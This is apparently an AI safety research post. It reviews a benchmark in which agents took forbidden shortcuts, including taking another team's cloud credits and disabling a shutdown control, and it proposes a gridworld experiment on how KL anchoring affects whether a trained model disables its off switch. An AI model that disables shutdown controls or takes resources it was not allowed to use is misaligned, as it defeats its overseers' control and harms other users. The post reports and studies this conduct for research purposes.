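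Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues checked the state of the computer after each run instead of relying on a judge. Each of their seven tasks has an official procedure and a tempting shortcut, such as taking another team's cloud credits or disabling a shutdown control. Ten models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%.

They also varied the circumstances one at a time. When the rules forbade the shortcut but the official procedure worked, models took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs. Blocking the official procedure raised this to 37. When the rules allowed the shortcut, models took it in 17 of 210 runs if it helped with the task and in one if it was useless.

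The last comparison is the closest these benchmarks come to an objective swap, because it changes whether the extra option is useful but not whether the models are allowed to use it. The models responded to usefulness, as one would expect of a retargetable system. But many of the shortcuts were ordinary rule-breaking to finish a job, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no evidence of coherent planning against users' intentions.

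Avoiding shortcuts barely reduced task completion when the official procedure worked, since the models then finished 98.9% of tasks. When the procedure was blocked, they finished only 12.0%. In one blocked task, GPT-5.5 reported a budget shortfall and left the task unfinished, while GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team.

Two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of the shortcuts, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 took none. We can't attribute these differences to anchoring, because the companies used different training data, rewards and methods. A test of anchoring needs to compare versions of one model that differ only in the anchor and the objective.

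### An experiment that would vary both

A small text world would be enough for a first test. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) adapts a set of gridworlds so that language models can read them and choose moves. One of these worlds tests whether an agent resists interruption. Çağatan and Zhao used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters in several other worlds, but in the interruption world they tested only models they had not trained.

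Suppose a new world has six possible outcomes. In two of them, the agent delivers a parcel and accepts shutdown. One of these deliveries is familiar to the base policy and the other is not. The remaining four outcomes are deliveries that the agent can complete only by disabling its off switch. Researchers could fine-tune a small model on demonstrations until its outcomes have roughly these frequencies:

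- familiar delivery, then shutdown: 98%
- unfamiliar delivery, then shutdown: 1%
- each of the four deliveries that require disabling the switch: 0.25%

The objective gives a reward of 1 for one outcome and 0 for the others. Rearranging these rewards produces only six objectives, so the researchers can train on all of them. A procedure that always finds the rewarded outcome will disable the switch under four of the six.

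They would then repeat the training with several KL penalty weights β. For the exact best policy, let k = exp(1/β). When the reward is for one of the deliveries that require disabling the switch, the probability of disabling it is

$$\frac{0.0025\,k + 0.0075}{0.0025\,k + 0.9975}.$$

This exceeds one half when k is greater than 393, which means that β is below about 0.167. The table gives the predictions.

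| β | Success at the familiar delivery when rewarded | Success at the unfamiliar delivery when rewarded | Chance of disabling the switch when a delivery that requires it is rewarded | Objectives that favour disabling the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 3% | 1% | 0 of 6 |
| 0.25 | Nearly 100% | 36% | 13% | 0 of 6 |
| 0.2 | Nearly 100% | 60% | 28% | 0 of 6 |
| 0.15 | Nearly 100% | 89% | 67% | 4 of 6 |
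| 0.1 | Nearly 100% | 99.6% | 98% | 4 of 6 |
| No penalty | 100% | 100% | 100% | 4 of 6 |

The unfamiliar delivery measures how much capability the anchor takes away, because the task is useful and doesn't require option-seeking. In theory, its success rate can reach about 80% before training starts to favour disabling the switch under four objectives. If real training gave a worse trade-off, the anchor would reduce capability more than the formula implies. A better trade-off would mean that training is harder to retarget for some reason that the formula leaves out.

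The researchers should report the probabilities as well as the count of objectives. A 28% chance of disabling an off switch would be alarming, but the count doesn't distinguish it from a 1% chance. The same runs can test Turner's criterion for retargetable training, which compares how often training reaches an outcome before and after the rewards are swapped. At β = 0.25, the agent is expected to make the unfamiliar delivery 36% of the time when that delivery is rewarded. If the researchers move the reward to a delivery that requires disabling the switch, the agent is expected to make that delivery only 12% of the time, so the training would not meet the criterion.

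With a different base policy, a strong anchor can preserve option-seeking and make it more common than training without a penalty would. Suppose the base policy makes each of the four deliveries that require disabling the switch 24.5% of the time, and each of the other two 1% of the time. With β = 1, the best policy then disables the switch under all six objectives, compared with four when there is no penalty.

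Reinforcement learning might also fail to find a rare outcome, which would look like successful anchoring. If the base policy reaches an outcome 0.25% of the time, a batch of 500 runs will miss it more than a quarter of the time. The researchers should first confirm that training without a penalty finds each of the six outcomes when it is rewarded. If it doesn't, they would need longer training or easier starting positions before comparing penalties.

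Researchers also need to check that the model understands the switch. In Çağatan and Zhao's interruption world, Qwen3-235B-Thinking seemed very safe, with a score close to the estimated maximum, but its reasoning showed that it walked into the interruption square because it had mistaken the square's letter for an item to collect. Changing the symbols and asking the model to predict what each object does would help detect such mistakes.

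The experiment would take 216 training runs, covering six objectives, six penalty settings and two base policies, with three repetitions of each combination. Using small models would keep the compute manageable. After training, the researchers could add Hoscilowicz's suffixes to the prompts and measure how much of the anchor's effect remains. They could also replace the KL penalty with a quantilizer, an action mask or MONA's one-step rewards, and compare these methods on the same six objectives.
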